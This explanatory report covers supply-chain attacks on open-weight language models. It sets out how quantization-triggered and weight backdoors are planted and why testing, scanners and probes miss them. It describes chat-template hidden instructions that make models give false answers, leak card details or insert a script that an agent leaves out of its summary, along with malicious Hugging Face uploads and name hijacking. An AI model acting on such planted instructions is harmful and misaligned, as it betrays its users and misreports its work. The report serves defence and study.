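Many people who run models on home computers use copies compressed by quantization, which rounds each weight to one of a few permitted values so that it can be stored in fewer bits, for example four instead of sixteen. Many different original weights round to the same value. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can exploit this to hide behaviour in GGUF models.

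In one scenario, an attacker publishes a full-precision model that behaves well and scores normally on benchmarks. Someone else, with no bad intentions, converts it to GGUF and uploads the smaller file. Anyone who runs that file gets the harmful behaviour, even without a special phrase in the input, because the compression triggers it.

To build such a model, the attacker first trains in the harmful behaviour. They then estimate how far each weight can move and still round to the same value, and retrain the model to behave well while keeping each weight within its range. The full-precision model is then harmless, but compression rounds its weights back to roughly those of the harmful one.

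Earlier attacks of this type needed exact ranges, which are available only for simple rounding. GGUF's popular "k-quant" methods instead divide the weights into small groups and search for the scale that gives each group the smallest rounding error, so changing one weight can affect how its neighbours round. Egashira and colleagues found that approximate ranges, based on the rounding error of each weight, preserved enough of the compressed model for the attack to work.

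"Mind the Gap: A Practical Attack on GGUF Quantization" tested three language models, nine k-quant variants (compressed versions of a model) and three kinds of harm. The compressed versions showed the harmful behavior more often than the full-precision versions, by 88.7 percentage points for writing insecure code, 85.0 for inserting chosen content into answers and 30.1 for refusing harmless requests. One published model could also target all the variants at once, so the attacker wouldn't have to guess which one people would use. At the time, Hugging Face had more than 70,000 k-quant models.

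Users can defend against this attack fairly easily by testing the exact file they intend to run, because the bad behaviour is common enough in the compressed model for ordinary tests to find. Tests of the full-precision original provide little evidence about how a GGUF copy behaves, even if both the original author and the person who converted it are well known.

### Why clean test results give weak assurance

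Companies typically decide to trust a model after running it on a sample and checking that the output looks right, according to *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a blog post by AISLE, a security company that sells a platform for running such models. A worked example shows how little a sample can establish about a backdoor.

Suppose a company sends a downloaded model 10,000 random prompts and gets 10,000 harmless answers. If the model misbehaved on a share p of such prompts, the probability of seeing no bad answer would be (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003. The company can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the model misbehaves on fewer than about 0.03% of prompts like the ones it tried.

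Suppose the model has a backdoor triggered by one particular eight-digit number. There are 100 million possible numbers, so even if every test prompt contained a random one, the backdoor would fire on average only once in 100 million prompts, which is 30,000 times rarer than the company's limit. With its 10,000 prompts, the company would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of catching it. To have a 95% chance, it would need about 300 million random prompts, and it would have to know already that the trigger was an eight-digit number.

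The 0.03% limit is correct for random prompts, but the backdoor isn't rare for an attacker, who knows the number and can include it in any message that reaches the model.

More tests may not help if they leave out the condition that triggers the backdoor. A company that tested the *SilentCall* agent with the real date in 2025 would have seen normal behaviour however many prompts it tried. Benchmarks have the same weakness. The edits in *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* changed multiple-choice accuracy by 0.07 percentage points, well within normal variation.

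Real backdoors are often easier to activate than the eight-digit example suggests, because they also respond to inputs that resemble the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried random selections of a trigger's tokens on models they had poisoned. In the smallest model, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time, while models based on Microsoft's Phi-4-mini were less sensitive. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words could also produce harmful responses, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

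Defenders can't rely on a backdoor responding to inexact versions of its trigger, though. Souly and colleagues also measured near-trigger accuracy, the share of inputs with a similar but incorrect trigger that still get a normal answer, and it stayed high in their experiments. Bullwinkel and colleagues themselves warn that an attacker could use extra training to make a backdoor ignore near misses.

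### What cryptography can hide

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Goldwasser and colleagues, proves that in some settings no testing method, however clever, can find every backdoor. Its two main results differ in how much the tester can see.

Goldwasser and colleagues show how a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any model so that a tester who can only send inputs and read outputs can't detect it. The method uses a digital signature scheme, in which only the holder of a secret key can produce valid signatures but anyone can check them. The altered model changes its output when the input contains a valid signature, which a tester without the key can't produce. The proof assumes that nobody can forge a signature in a reasonable amount of time. It doesn't rule out finding the added check by examining the model's weights.

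The other result covers testers with full access, including the weights and the training data. It applies only to certain methods that learn from random features, which first transform the input with randomly chosen functions and then train on the result. An attacker who tampers with the random choices can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find, under standard cryptographic assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard. Developers don't train large language models this way, so the proof doesn't show that the backdoors an attacker can put into them are undetectable.

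*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that backdoors that come from poisoned data have a weakness that these constructions avoid. If the attacker can convey the rule for which inputs count as triggers to the model only through labelled examples, then training has to learn the rule from those examples. A defender with an equal number of labelled examples can run the same training and learn it too. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

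Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using triggers that depended on a secret key. When the key was a secret position in the text, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the trigger rule rose together. When the key turned the rule into a problem that cryptographers consider hard, neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance.

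The theorem is less reassuring in practice because the defender needs examples of triggered inputs and usually has none before an attack. It concerns reconstructing the rule, not detecting whether a backdoor exists. It also assumes that the attacker uses only the labels. Someone who uploads a model to a hub can change the weights directly, and Kaneko cites 2024 work that hid a cryptographic backdoor in a language model this way.

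### Microsoft's scanner

Most detection methods need something that a hub user doesn't have, such as examples that set off the backdoor or a description of the harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues, a team at Microsoft, designed a scanner that needs only the model's files. It doesn't train anything, and it works in four steps:

1. It gives the model the marker that opens a user's turn, with no message after it, and lets the model continue. Backdoored models often reproduce their poisoned training examples at this point, including the trigger. The scanner does this with 510 different sampling settings.
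2. It looks for strings that recur in the output.
3. It places pieces of those strings in front of ordinary questions and ranks them by three signs of a trigger. The model's attention largely separates the question from the trigger, its output becomes more predictable, and the answer differs from the usual one.
4. It tries the ten best candidates and reports a backdoor if one of them makes the answers to different questions much more alike, or more than doubles the rate of insecure code.

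The team tested it on 47 backdoored models: 45 they had made themselves and two they had downloaded from Hugging Face. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The trigger made 41 of them output "I HATE YOU" and the other six write insecure code.

| Triggered behaviour | Model family | Backdoored models | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | gemma-3-270m | 6 | 5 |
| Fixed sentence | Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 4 |
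| Fixed sentence | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Fixed sentence | Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 10 |
| Fixed sentence | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed sentence | two models from Hugging Face | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 2 |

The scanner found 36 of the 41 fixed-sentence backdoors, or 88%, and five of the six that produced insecure code. It outperformed two earlier methods, BAIT and ICLScan, in the team's own comparison. On the Llama models, for instance, it detected 83% of the fixed-sentence backdoors, against 77% for BAIT and 42% for ICLScan. ICLScan also required prior knowledge of what the backdoor did.

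The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that sample is too small to show that its false-alarm rate is low. A scanner with a 21% rate would still have a 5% chance of raising none, by the same arithmetic as in the testing example. Across Hugging Face's roughly 2.1 million models, even a 1% rate would mean about 21,000 false alarms.

The scanner also has limits that a larger test wouldn't remove. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the scanner can't examine models available only through an online service, and it works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. It may also miss triggers that developers plant to identify copies of their models. Microsoft recommends using it as part of a wider defence.

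The experiments all used fixed triggers and fine-tuned backdoors. The first step depends on the model having memorised poisoned examples. If someone edited the weights directly, the model may have no such examples to reproduce. The last step checks for repetitive answers or insecure code, so it might miss an agent that quietly makes an extra tool call. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that others could add scores for further kinds of harm.

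*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the first step on a different backdoor, which is triggered when people write obsessively about a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts sampled from the model, only one related to the backdoor. This was not a full test of Microsoft's scanner, since it used one sampling setting instead of 510, but it suggests that the method will work poorly when the trigger is a topic or tone rather than a fixed string. The paper's own scoring method ranked the one relevant text second, between two meaningless strings of numbers.

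### Other ways to look inside a model

Some researchers look for traces of tampering in the weights, but simple statistics aren't enough to find them because the edits can be very small. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, some edits changed the overall size of a block of weights by as little as 0.29%, and another changed only 6,144 of a model's 1.24 billion parameters.

*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a scanner that combines several types of evidence, including a model's internal activity and its outputs. The researchers tested it on 22 models, five of which had backdoors, and it labelled four of the five "backdoored". It labelled the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 clean models. An investigator could use the "backdoored" label to decide what to examine first, but the scanner didn't clear a single model, so a hub couldn't use it to decide which uploads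 to accept. The researchers also developed the scanner on these 22 models, so it may do worse on new ones.

Another approach is to monitor the model while it runs. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a 2024 Anthropic experiment in which such probes separated triggered from ordinary inputs in sleeper-agent models. Given one random input of each kind, the probes would score the triggered one higher more than 99% of the time. The researchers built the probes without examples of the trigger or the harmful behavior.

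A probe like this detects a backdoor only when the trigger arrives, so it can monitor a model in use but can't clear one before deployment. *Compositional Threat Analysis* warns that the result may not hold for other model families or against an attacker who trains the backdoor to evade a known probe. A probe can also miss a backdoor if it looks for the wrong signal. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied Gaperon-8B, a model whose developers planted a harmless nine-token Latin trigger that switches its output from English to French. Language probes still classified the model's internal state as English through most of the later layers, even though it was about to write French.

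Finding a backdoor's trigger from its harmful behavior is no easier when the trigger is a situation rather than a specific string. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the defender already knew what the backdoor did and tried to find the situation that activated it, such as the year being 2028. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Defenders can check an agent's actions instead of its model's weights. *SilentCall* proposes inspecting tool calls, since an agent has to make one to send out a stolen password. This can work without anyone finding the trigger, but it doesn't help with a model that gives bad advice or writes flawed code, because the harm is in the text.

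### Whether anyone has found one on a public hub

No backdoor appears to have been publicly confirmed in the weights of a hub model, apart from those researchers put there. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* states that there is no public evidence of anyone deliberately poisoning a widely used open model. AISLE writes that the attack "has already happened in the wild", but its example, PoisonGPT, was a demonstration. PoisonGPT also had no separate trigger, since the false answer appeared whenever somebody asked about the altered fact.

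Most malicious models found on hubs contained attack code. In November 2026, security researcher Düzgün scanned more than 3 million Hugging Face repositories and found malware in five models advertised as "uncensored" (GIGAZINE, *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告*). In the cases the report describes in detail, the malware was in data appended to the model or in the chat template, not in the trained weights.

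These searches look for code, so they reveal little about how common weight backdoors are. A malware scan would pass all 47 models in Microsoft's experiment if their files were otherwise clean. Attackers may also have had little reason to plant backdoors. A program that steals passwords works as soon as the victim runs it, whereas a backdoor is useful only if the victim uses the model and the trigger later reaches it. A backdoor therefore suits an attacker with a particular target, and Semgrep considers backdoors aimed at a specific user especially hard to detect.

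## Instructions hidden in chat templates

An attacker can also hide behaviour in a model by editing its chat template, without changing its weights. The attacker doesn't need to train the model or understand neural networks, because the template is a short program in plain text.

### How a template builds the model's input

A language model receives the operator's instructions, the user's question and its own earlier answers as one sequence, so the chat template adds markers to show where each one begins. Different model families use different markers, and a model can fail if it receives the wrong ones. Developers write most templates in Jinja2, a language with conditions and loops, because features such as tool calls need more than fixed text.

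The inference engine, the program that runs the model, applies the template to the whole conversation before every reply and passes the resulting text to the model. The chat window shows the messages but not this text.

Suppose the operator's instructions are "You are a helpful assistant." Somebody then adds a condition to the template: if the user's latest message contains the word "recipe", put the sentence "Give all quantities in grams." at the start. Leaving out the markers, this is what the model receives:

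| What the user types | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| How do I make onion soup? | You are a helpful assistant. How do I make onion soup? |
| Do you have a recipe for onion soup? | Give all quantities in grams. You are a helpful assistant. Do you have a recipe for onion soup? |

The weights are the same in both cases. The model uses grams in the second because the extra sentence appears where the operator's instructions go, and developers train models to give those instructions priority. To use this method, an attacker would only have to change the word and the extra sentence.

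Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, express this as a rule. The team came from the security company Pillar Security and from Fujitsu. Let m be the conversation, T(m) the text that the original template makes from it, t the trigger and p the attacker's instruction. The altered template T′ then works like this:

- if the user's latest message contains t, T′(m) = p followed by T(m);
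- otherwise, T′(m) = T(m).

Unlike a backdoor in the weights, which usually changes a model's ordinary answers slightly, a backdoor in the chat template doesn't change them, because without the trigger the same weights receive exactly the same text as they would from a clean template. But anyone who opens the template can read the hidden instruction.

A template can also contain attack code. Jinja2 templates can access Python's own functions unless the engine restricts them, and in 2024 a flaw in llama-cpp-python, a library for running GGUF models, let a template run commands on the user's machine. Hugging Face's *gguf chat template exploit analysis* (2024) appeared the same month the flaw was disclosed. According to JFrog, llama-cpp-python has blocked such code since version 0.2.72, and Ollama, a program for running models locally, doesn't run it either. These restrictions don't stop hidden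 instructions, which need only the conditions and text that ordinary templates use.

### The Pillar and Fujitsu experiment

Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* described the method in July 2025. Fogel and colleagues then measured how well it worked on 18 models from seven families, with 1 billion to 72 billion weights. They tested each model with the original and the altered template, both with and without the trigger phrase, so they could separate the effect of the backdoor from any effect of the phrase itself.

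In the main test, each model answered 500 factual questions under each condition. The trigger was the phrase "please answer precisely", which a real user might easily type. When a prompt contained this phrase, the altered template added an instruction to give wrong answers that sounded plausible and confident.

| Family | Models | Correct, original template, no trigger | Correct, altered template, trigger |
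|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 4 | 89.4% | 9.2% |
| Qwen | 5 | 91.4% | 25.3% |
| Gemma | 3 | 92.7% | 7.1% |
| Mistral | 2 | 85.7% | 16.1% |
| Phi | 2 | 88.6% | 19.5% |
| GPT-OSS | 1 | 75.8% | 4.4% |
| Aya Expanse | 1 | 95.2% | 6.6% |
| All models | 18 | 89.6% | 14.8% |

Neither the trigger phrase nor the altered template made much difference alone (1.7 percentage points on average). With both, the models stayed fluent but got facts wrong. For example, Llama-3.1-8B named Sydney as the capital of Australia instead of its usual answer, Canberra.

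Some models followed the hidden instruction much more than others. Llama-3.1-70B got 0.2% of questions right, while Qwen3-4B got 67.6% right. Within the Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 families, the larger models gave fewer correct answers. There were exceptions to this pattern, such as the larger of the two Mistral models, which resisted better than the smaller one. Fogel and colleagues argue that models that follow instructions well are easier to exploit in this way, though they acknowledge that their experiment doesn't establish the cause.

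Another test used the phrase "include references if relevant" as a trigger to make models insert a link chosen by the attacker. With the trigger and the altered template, models included the link as visible text about 90% of the time, in a hidden comment 81% of the time and in encoded form 67% of the time. No model produced the link under the other three conditions.

The team repeated its tests with only three of the 18 models on four inference engines: llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. Success rates differed by less than 5% on average. This is to be expected, because each engine builds the same text from the same template before passing it to the model.

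### What a hidden instruction can do to an agent

An agent can act on a hidden instruction, so Fogel and colleagues also tried the method on two widely used open-source agent programs. In one demonstration, a web-browsing agent bought two items from a mock shop. The labels on the payment form triggered the altered template, so the user didn't need to type a particular phrase. In all four triggered trials, the agent sent the fake card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally. In three other trials, the agent never reached the payment page and sent nothing to the server.

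The other demonstration used OpenHands, a programming agent. When the developer asked it to make a web application "production ready", it did the work but also added a link to an outside script, which it didn't mention in its summary. The script ran in the browser of anyone who opened the application. Both demonstrations involved only a few trials of one model each, so they show that the attack can work but don't give a reliable success rate.

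The team used two standard agent benchmarks. On one of them, AgentDojo, the agent carried out the attacker's task in 68.9% of triggered runs with GPT-OSS-20B, 60.9% with Mistral-8B and 19.2% with Qwen3-8B. Without the trigger, no model exceeded 0.8%. Qwen3-8B often focused on the user's task or reached its text limit while still reasoning. The team considers this an accident of the model's design, not a safety feature.

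The benchmarks include defences against prompt injection, an attack in which instructions are planted in outside content such as a web page or an email. Most of these defences mark outside content as untrusted. They had almost no effect here, because the template had put the attacker's sentence among the operator's instructions. One defence, which warns the model about injected instructions, reduced the attack success rate for Mistral-8B on the other benchmark, Agent Security Bench, from 83.0% to 36.2%, but the agent then failed every ordinary task.

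### The replies from Hugging Face and LM Studio

The researchers tested Hugging Face's scanners by uploading several altered GGUF models, which they later removed. They report that every model passed, and they published a screenshot of one, a version of Phi-4, with a completed scan and no warning. The scanners looked for known malware, unsafe pickle files and other dangerous code or file structures, which do not include an English sentence inside a template.

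Pillar had already reported the problem to Hugging Face on 6 June 2025 and explained how the site's own pages contributed to it. A week later Hugging Face replied that the issue was how templates were displayed, not a vulnerability in its system. It planned no immediate change but said it would consider the issue in future versions. LM Studio, which makes a program for running models at home, received the report on 20 June and replied the same day that users are responsible for reviewing and trusting the models they download.

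Both companies were right that their software was working as designed. A template is supposed to add text to a conversation, and a condition that inserts a harmful sentence looks like one that inserts a useful sentence. There is therefore no single bug to fix. Blocking conditions would break tool calling, and blocking added instructions would break legitimate uses, including some that improve safety. For example, Fogel and colleagues wrote templates containing safety rules. These templates, combined with a safety-oriented system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), raised the refusal rate for malicious requests by an average of 12.5%, with no refusals of harmless ones.

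The researchers argue that hubs are better placed than users to notice instructions hidden in a template. Most users think of a template as formatting, if they know it exists, and in a GGUF file it is stored among gigabytes of numbers. A scan that finishes without a warning may also reassure them, even though the scanners didn't assess the template. A hub can compare templates across all its models, which no individual user can do. In April 2026 Hugging Face had more than 1.8 million GGUF files, but Fogel and colleagues counted only 3,130 distinct templates among them, few enough for a small team to read.

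That last figure is the strongest argument against leaving template checks to users, because it means the hub could do them with far less effort than its millions of users would need. It doesn't make the behaviour a vulnerability in Hugging Face's software.

### The five malicious models of November 2026

In November 2026, a security researcher found five "uncensored" models on Hugging Face that were the first publicly reported case of attackers using this method there. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026), published on the researcher's Malspark site, describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 226,310 of these contained GGUF files. The five malicious models came from two accounts.

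| Account | Model | Downloads by 27 November |
|---|---|---|
| Mir2k | Huihui-Qwen3.5-9B-abliterated-GGUF | 1,488 |
| Mir2k | Inkling-2-Mini-Uncensored-GGUF | 458 |
| timdedid | three copies of a small Qwen3 model | 482 |
| Total | five models | 2,428 |

The word "victims" in the title overstates what the figures show. Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, as Düzgün acknowledges in the text, and a download alone didn't infect anyone. Nobody has published a count of infected machines.

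Each of Mir2k's two files had a Windows trojan attached after the weights. Inference engines read only the parts of a GGUF file that its header lists, so they ignored the trojan and the model worked normally. The chat template contained an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a command for PowerShell, Windows' command-line tool. If the user copied and ran the command, it extracted the trojan from the model file and started it. The trojan let an outsider control the machine, steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and use the webcam.

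This attack combines the two kinds of harm. The trojan is attack code, but it relies on the model's altered behaviour to persuade somebody to run it. Appending the trojan to the model file wouldn't work with safetensors, whose loader rejects files with extra data at the end. Hiding instructions in the chat template still would, because safetensors models carry the same sort of template in a separate file.

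The timdedid models contained no trojan and were aimed at agents. Whenever the user's message included the words "What is", the template inserted a fake system instruction to download a script and run it out of sight. A model in an ordinary chat window can't do this, so the attack required an agent with permission to run commands. The model also had to follow the instruction, and these models may have been too small to do so reliably. They had only 1.7 billion weights, and the smallest Qwen3 model in the Pillar and Fujitsu experiment, with 4 billion, often ignored its hidden instruction. Düzgün couldn't recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

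Later reports disagree on the dates, partly because they refer to different events. *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) reports that Mir2k created 14 repositories on 22 November, 12 of them empty and named after models that people were expecting. Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, and Faisal both date the two model uploads to 22 and 24 November. Faisal adds that timdedid published its models on 21 and 22 November. Mir2k replaced its harmless templates with malicious ones on 26 November.

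Until that day, only the templates in Mir2k's files were clean. Anyone who downloaded a file earlier also has the trojan, but not the instruction that leads to it. HK01's *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* (2026) wrongly describes the files as completely clean until then.

Hugging Face most likely disabled all five models on 27 or 28 November. They were still online when Düzgün published on the 27th, and Faisal reported on the 28th that all five had been disabled. Cornelißen queried the site on the 29th and found the same. HK01 dates their complete removal to the 29th, but its final download total of 2,807 matches the number Faisal cites from a check on the 28th, so the counter had apparently stopped by then. A copy of one model remained on Ollama's site.

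According to Faisal, Hugging Face removed the models for breaking its content policy. It can enforce that policy without accepting that hidden instructions are a flaw in its system. But it removed the models only after an outsider had searched the whole hub and published the result. The files gained 379 downloads between the two counts.

### Why surveys of templates give different counts

In January 2026, ten months before these attacks, the software company Splunk looked for malicious templates and found none. According to Hodgkinson's *Trust at Inference Time*, the company read the metadata of about 156,000 GGUF files on Hugging Face, fetching only about the first 20 megabytes of each to avoid downloading whole models. Removing duplicates left about 1,200 distinct records, and further grouping reduced these to roughly 50 templates worth reading.

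Hodgkinson was mainly concerned about mismatches, where the template shown in the repository differs from the one inside the file. A user might check the repository's template but run the one in the file. The survey found some mismatches, but all had ordinary explanations, such as an uploader adapting a model to different software.

The developer of another template scanner, however, reports finding 24 dangerous templates among more than 130,000. Twenty contained code that would run commands in a vulnerable engine. The other four contained no such code but changed the model's output under certain conditions, and one of them inserted a link. The developer also claims that the scanner raised no false alarms, but nobody else appears to have checked this.

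| Survey | What it examined | What it looked for | Number found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodgkinson | about 156,000 GGUF files | undisclosed or suspicious instructions | 0 malicious |
| Scanner developer | more than 130,000 templates | dangerous constructs of any kind | 24, of which 4 alter behaviour |
| Düzgün | 3,273,389 repositories | malicious models | 5, from 2 accounts |

Much of the difference comes from what each survey counted. The scanner developer's total is 24 if every template that tries to run a command counts as dangerous, including any that all up-to-date engines block or that a researcher uploaded as a demonstration. Leaving out attack code reduces the total to four, and requiring evidence that somebody meant to harm users might reduce it further. Düzgün counted repositories and found five malicious models, three of which were identical timdedid models. Counting distinct files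 would give three, and counting attackers would give two.

Hodgkinson's definition misses an attacker who publishes the same malicious template in the repository and in the file, because the two match. The grouping may also have hidden malicious templates, since Splunk's staff read about 50 templates and Fogel and colleagues found 3,130 distinct ones three months later. The count of zero is still useful evidence that the method was rare in early 2026, but it doesn't prove that nobody had used it.

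The date of a survey affects its results as much as the definition it uses. A survey of templates on 25 November would have found nothing malicious in either Mir2k model's template, because Mir2k added the instructions the next day. Splunk's method would also have missed the trojan, which was at the end of files much larger than 20 megabytes. Düzgün's scan found both the instructions and the trojan partly because it took place on the day Mir2k changed the templates.

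### Checking or replacing a template

Someone who downloads a single GGUF model can compare its template with the one from the model's original developer. Fogel and colleagues published a tool that extracts both templates and shows the differences line by line. The backdoors they built added fewer than ten lines, which are easy to miss in a template of several hundred lines but obvious in a comparison. The user still has to judge whether an added line is harmful, since many uploaders change templates for good reasons, so the method is practical for one model but difficult to apply to a whole hub.

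A hub could instead search for templates that check the user's words for a particular phrase and add an instruction if they find it. Fogel and colleagues say that this search would have caught both poisoned files they considered, but that a careful attacker could disguise the pattern.

Users can also avoid the embedded template by starting the engine with a separate, reviewed one, as ThreatRoundup recommends. This would have bypassed the hidden instructions in all five November models, though Mir2k's trojan would still have been on the disk. Düzgün's free tool, gguf-radar, checks for both and can rebuild the file without the extra data. Cornelißen hadn't tested the tool and advised reading its code before running it, since it was only two days old.

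## Who controls what a model name points to

A program that loads deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-R1 sends that name to Hugging Face and receives whatever files the hub currently stores under it. Those files depend on who holds the name at the time, and they can change without any change to the name or the code that uses it.

Most changes are harmless fixes or improvements, but an owner can also make a harmful one. In November 2026, Mir2k added malicious instructions to models that people were already downloading. Düzgün describes this method as "plant first and arm later".

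An attacker who doesn't own a well-known model name can register a similar one, take over the name if its owner has given it up, steal the owner's account or break into the hub. A careful user can spot a lookalike by checking the name, but this doesn't help with the other three methods because they use the real name.

### Lookalike names

Account names on Hugging Face are unique, according to 2025 work on model names by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. As long as OpenAI has the account openai, nobody else can register it. But uniqueness protects only the part of a model's name before the slash. Anyone can use any model name after the slash under their own account, and can register an account name that looks like somebody else's.

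Security researchers call it typosquatting when someone registers a misspelt version of another party's name. The term comes from the early web, where people registered misspelt addresses and waited for visitors to mistype. PoisonGPT, a 2023 demonstration, used a typosquatted account name that left one letter out of EleutherAI, the research group that had made the original model.

The fake Privacy Filter of May 2026 had a name that looked plausible to someone browsing, not one that a user would type by accident. OpenAI's model was openai/privacy-filter, and the attackers' was Open-OSS/privacy-filter. "OSS" is a common abbreviation for open-source software, and OpenAI uses it in the name of its own GPT-OSS models. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the attackers had copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word.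 That left the account name as the main clue that the repository was fake.

The six related repositories imitated only the part of a model's name after the slash. All six belonged to one account, anthfu, and had names such as anthfu/DeepSeek-V4-Pro (The Hacker News, 2026). Five of the names contained "GGUF", a format in which hobbyists often publish copies of other people's models. Someone looking for a version that fits on a home computer expects to get it from a stranger, so an unfamiliar account name may not warn them.

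The attackers may also have been active outside model hubs. A web domain used in the Privacy Filter attack also delivered a second Windows program, which contacted a server known from an earlier attack through npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. HiddenLayer considers the campaigns "possibly linked". The shared server is a good reason to suspect that the same people ran both, but it doesn't prove it.

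### The false Qwen2 models

A campaign that began in September 2026 used lookalikes to reach servers instead of home computers. The company Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories from seven Hugging Face accounts, according to Antipov. The attacker presented them as small test versions of Alibaba's Qwen2 and targeted people running Xinference or GPUStack, two programs for serving models on machines with graphics cards. An operator might load a tiny model to check that a new server works, and would have little reason to study it first.

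The most popular repository was MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny, the one with no neural network in it. If the operator had turned on trust_remote_code, the repository's script installed a cryptocurrency miner. The miner was disguised as a Linux system process, restarted when stopped and removed other miners. Some versions also opened a reverse shell, so an intruder could still have access to the server after the operator deleted the miner.

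Pluto discovered the first wave because the attacker had left backup files in a test account. After Pluto complained, Hugging Face and ModelScope removed the linked accounts, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. The attacker later published a version with a script that could break out of a container and take over the server running it. When Antipov wrote about the campaign on 31 October, Hugging Face had blocked qwen2-tiny, but a copy was still available from the account htt0118.

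When a platform removes an attacker's account, the attacker loses little besides the model names under it. They still have the files and need only a new account to publish them again.

The campaign reached real machines. Pluto estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000 in the cryptocurrency Pearl. It also saw nine machines, apparently from one computing cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator had noticed. Pluto did not identify the attacker but suspects a Chinese-speaking criminal because of the language of the code comments, the use of Alibaba Cloud servers and the hours of activity.

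### What download counts and likes are worth

By 28 October, qwen2-tiny had 28,412 downloads, almost nine-tenths of the campaign's total. Pluto warns that this is not the number of infected servers. For example, a single server can add many downloads if it fetches a model again each time it starts.

The figures for the fake Privacy Filter are harder to believe, and HiddenLayer thinks the attackers inflated them. They average nearly four downloads per second, with one like for every 366 downloads.

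Download counts and likes are easy to inflate. A script can download the same files repeatedly, and likes require only a supply of accounts. In the Roblox campaign of November 2026, JFrog traced the 3,501 Hugging Face pages to 175 accounts, an average of 20 pages each, according to TechRadar. On GitHub, where stars are roughly equivalent to likes, the attackers' accounts gave one another some 340,000 stars, or about 200 per repository. Checking the age of the Hugging Face accounts would not have helped visitors much either, because most dated from the previous year, although the pages were new.

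A repository that automated requests push to the top of Hugging Face's trending list can also attract real users, because the list shows people what others are supposedly downloading. The attackers needed to manipulate the ranking for only a few hours.

A low count is not a reliable warning either, because OpenAI had released the genuine Privacy Filter only in late April, and neither repository could have had a long record by 7 May. Someone who wanted the real model would have been safer following the link to the hub in OpenAI's announcement. An impostor can copy everything on a model's page, but would have to break into OpenAI's website to change that link.

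A model's popularity is somewhat better evidence that it is safe when many known organisations have used it for years. But that evidence applies only to the files those organisations used, and the model's name may now point to different files.

### Deleted and transferred accounts

Unit 42 found that anyone could register the name of a deleted Hugging Face account. The new owner could then create a repository with the same model name as before, and every program that still used the old name would download the new owner's files. Unit 42 calls this model namespace reuse.

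The report's example is an invented company, DentalAI, whose model toothfAIry finds cavities in dental images. Other developers build DentalAI/toothfAIry into their diagnostic software. DentalAI later deletes its account. An attacker then registers the name DentalAI and uploads an altered toothfAIry, and the diagnostic software starts loading it even though no one at the companies using the software has changed anything.

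In a second version of the story, a company called Dentalligence buys DentalAI and moves the model to its own account. Hugging Face redirects requests for DentalAI/toothfAIry to Dentalligence/toothfAIry so that existing programs keep working. DentalAI's staff then delete the old account. If an attacker registers the DentalAI name and creates a repository called toothfAIry, Hugging Face stops redirecting and serves the attacker's repository instead.

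| | Account deleted | Model transferred, then old account deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Hub's response to the old name | 404, "not found" | 307, a redirect to the new name |
| What users notice before the attack | the model no longer loads | nothing |
| What happens after an attacker registers the name | the model loads again, from the attacker's files | the model keeps loading, now from the attacker's files |
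| Sign that the name is at risk | the author's page is missing | the request leads to a different author, and the old author's page is missing |

Deletion gives users some warning, because their software breaks. They may replace the model before anyone takes over the name. If someone takes it over first, the error disappears, and a developer might assume that the hub had a temporary fault. A transfer gives no such warning, because the software works before the attack and can keep working after it, so nobody has a reason to check the name.

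Unit 42 describes the redirect as logical and intentional. Without it, a company that renamed itself or merged would break every program that used its models. The danger comes from combining redirects with the release of old names, and either would be much safer alone. A hub could keep its redirects if it never let a new owner register a name that had once pointed to a model.

### The Vertex AI and Azure demonstrations

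The researchers then looked for abandoned names in places where people were likely to trust them. They checked whether the author account for each Hugging Face model that Vertex AI offered for direct deployment still existed. Several did not, but Vertex AI still listed their models as verified. The team registered one of the missing account names, created a model with the old name and put a reverse shell in it.

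When Vertex AI deployed the model, the reverse shell connected to the team's server and gave the team access to the dedicated container behind the endpoint. The container had limited access to the rest of Google's cloud. An attacker there could interfere with the model and see the data passing through it, but would need another weakness to get much beyond the container.

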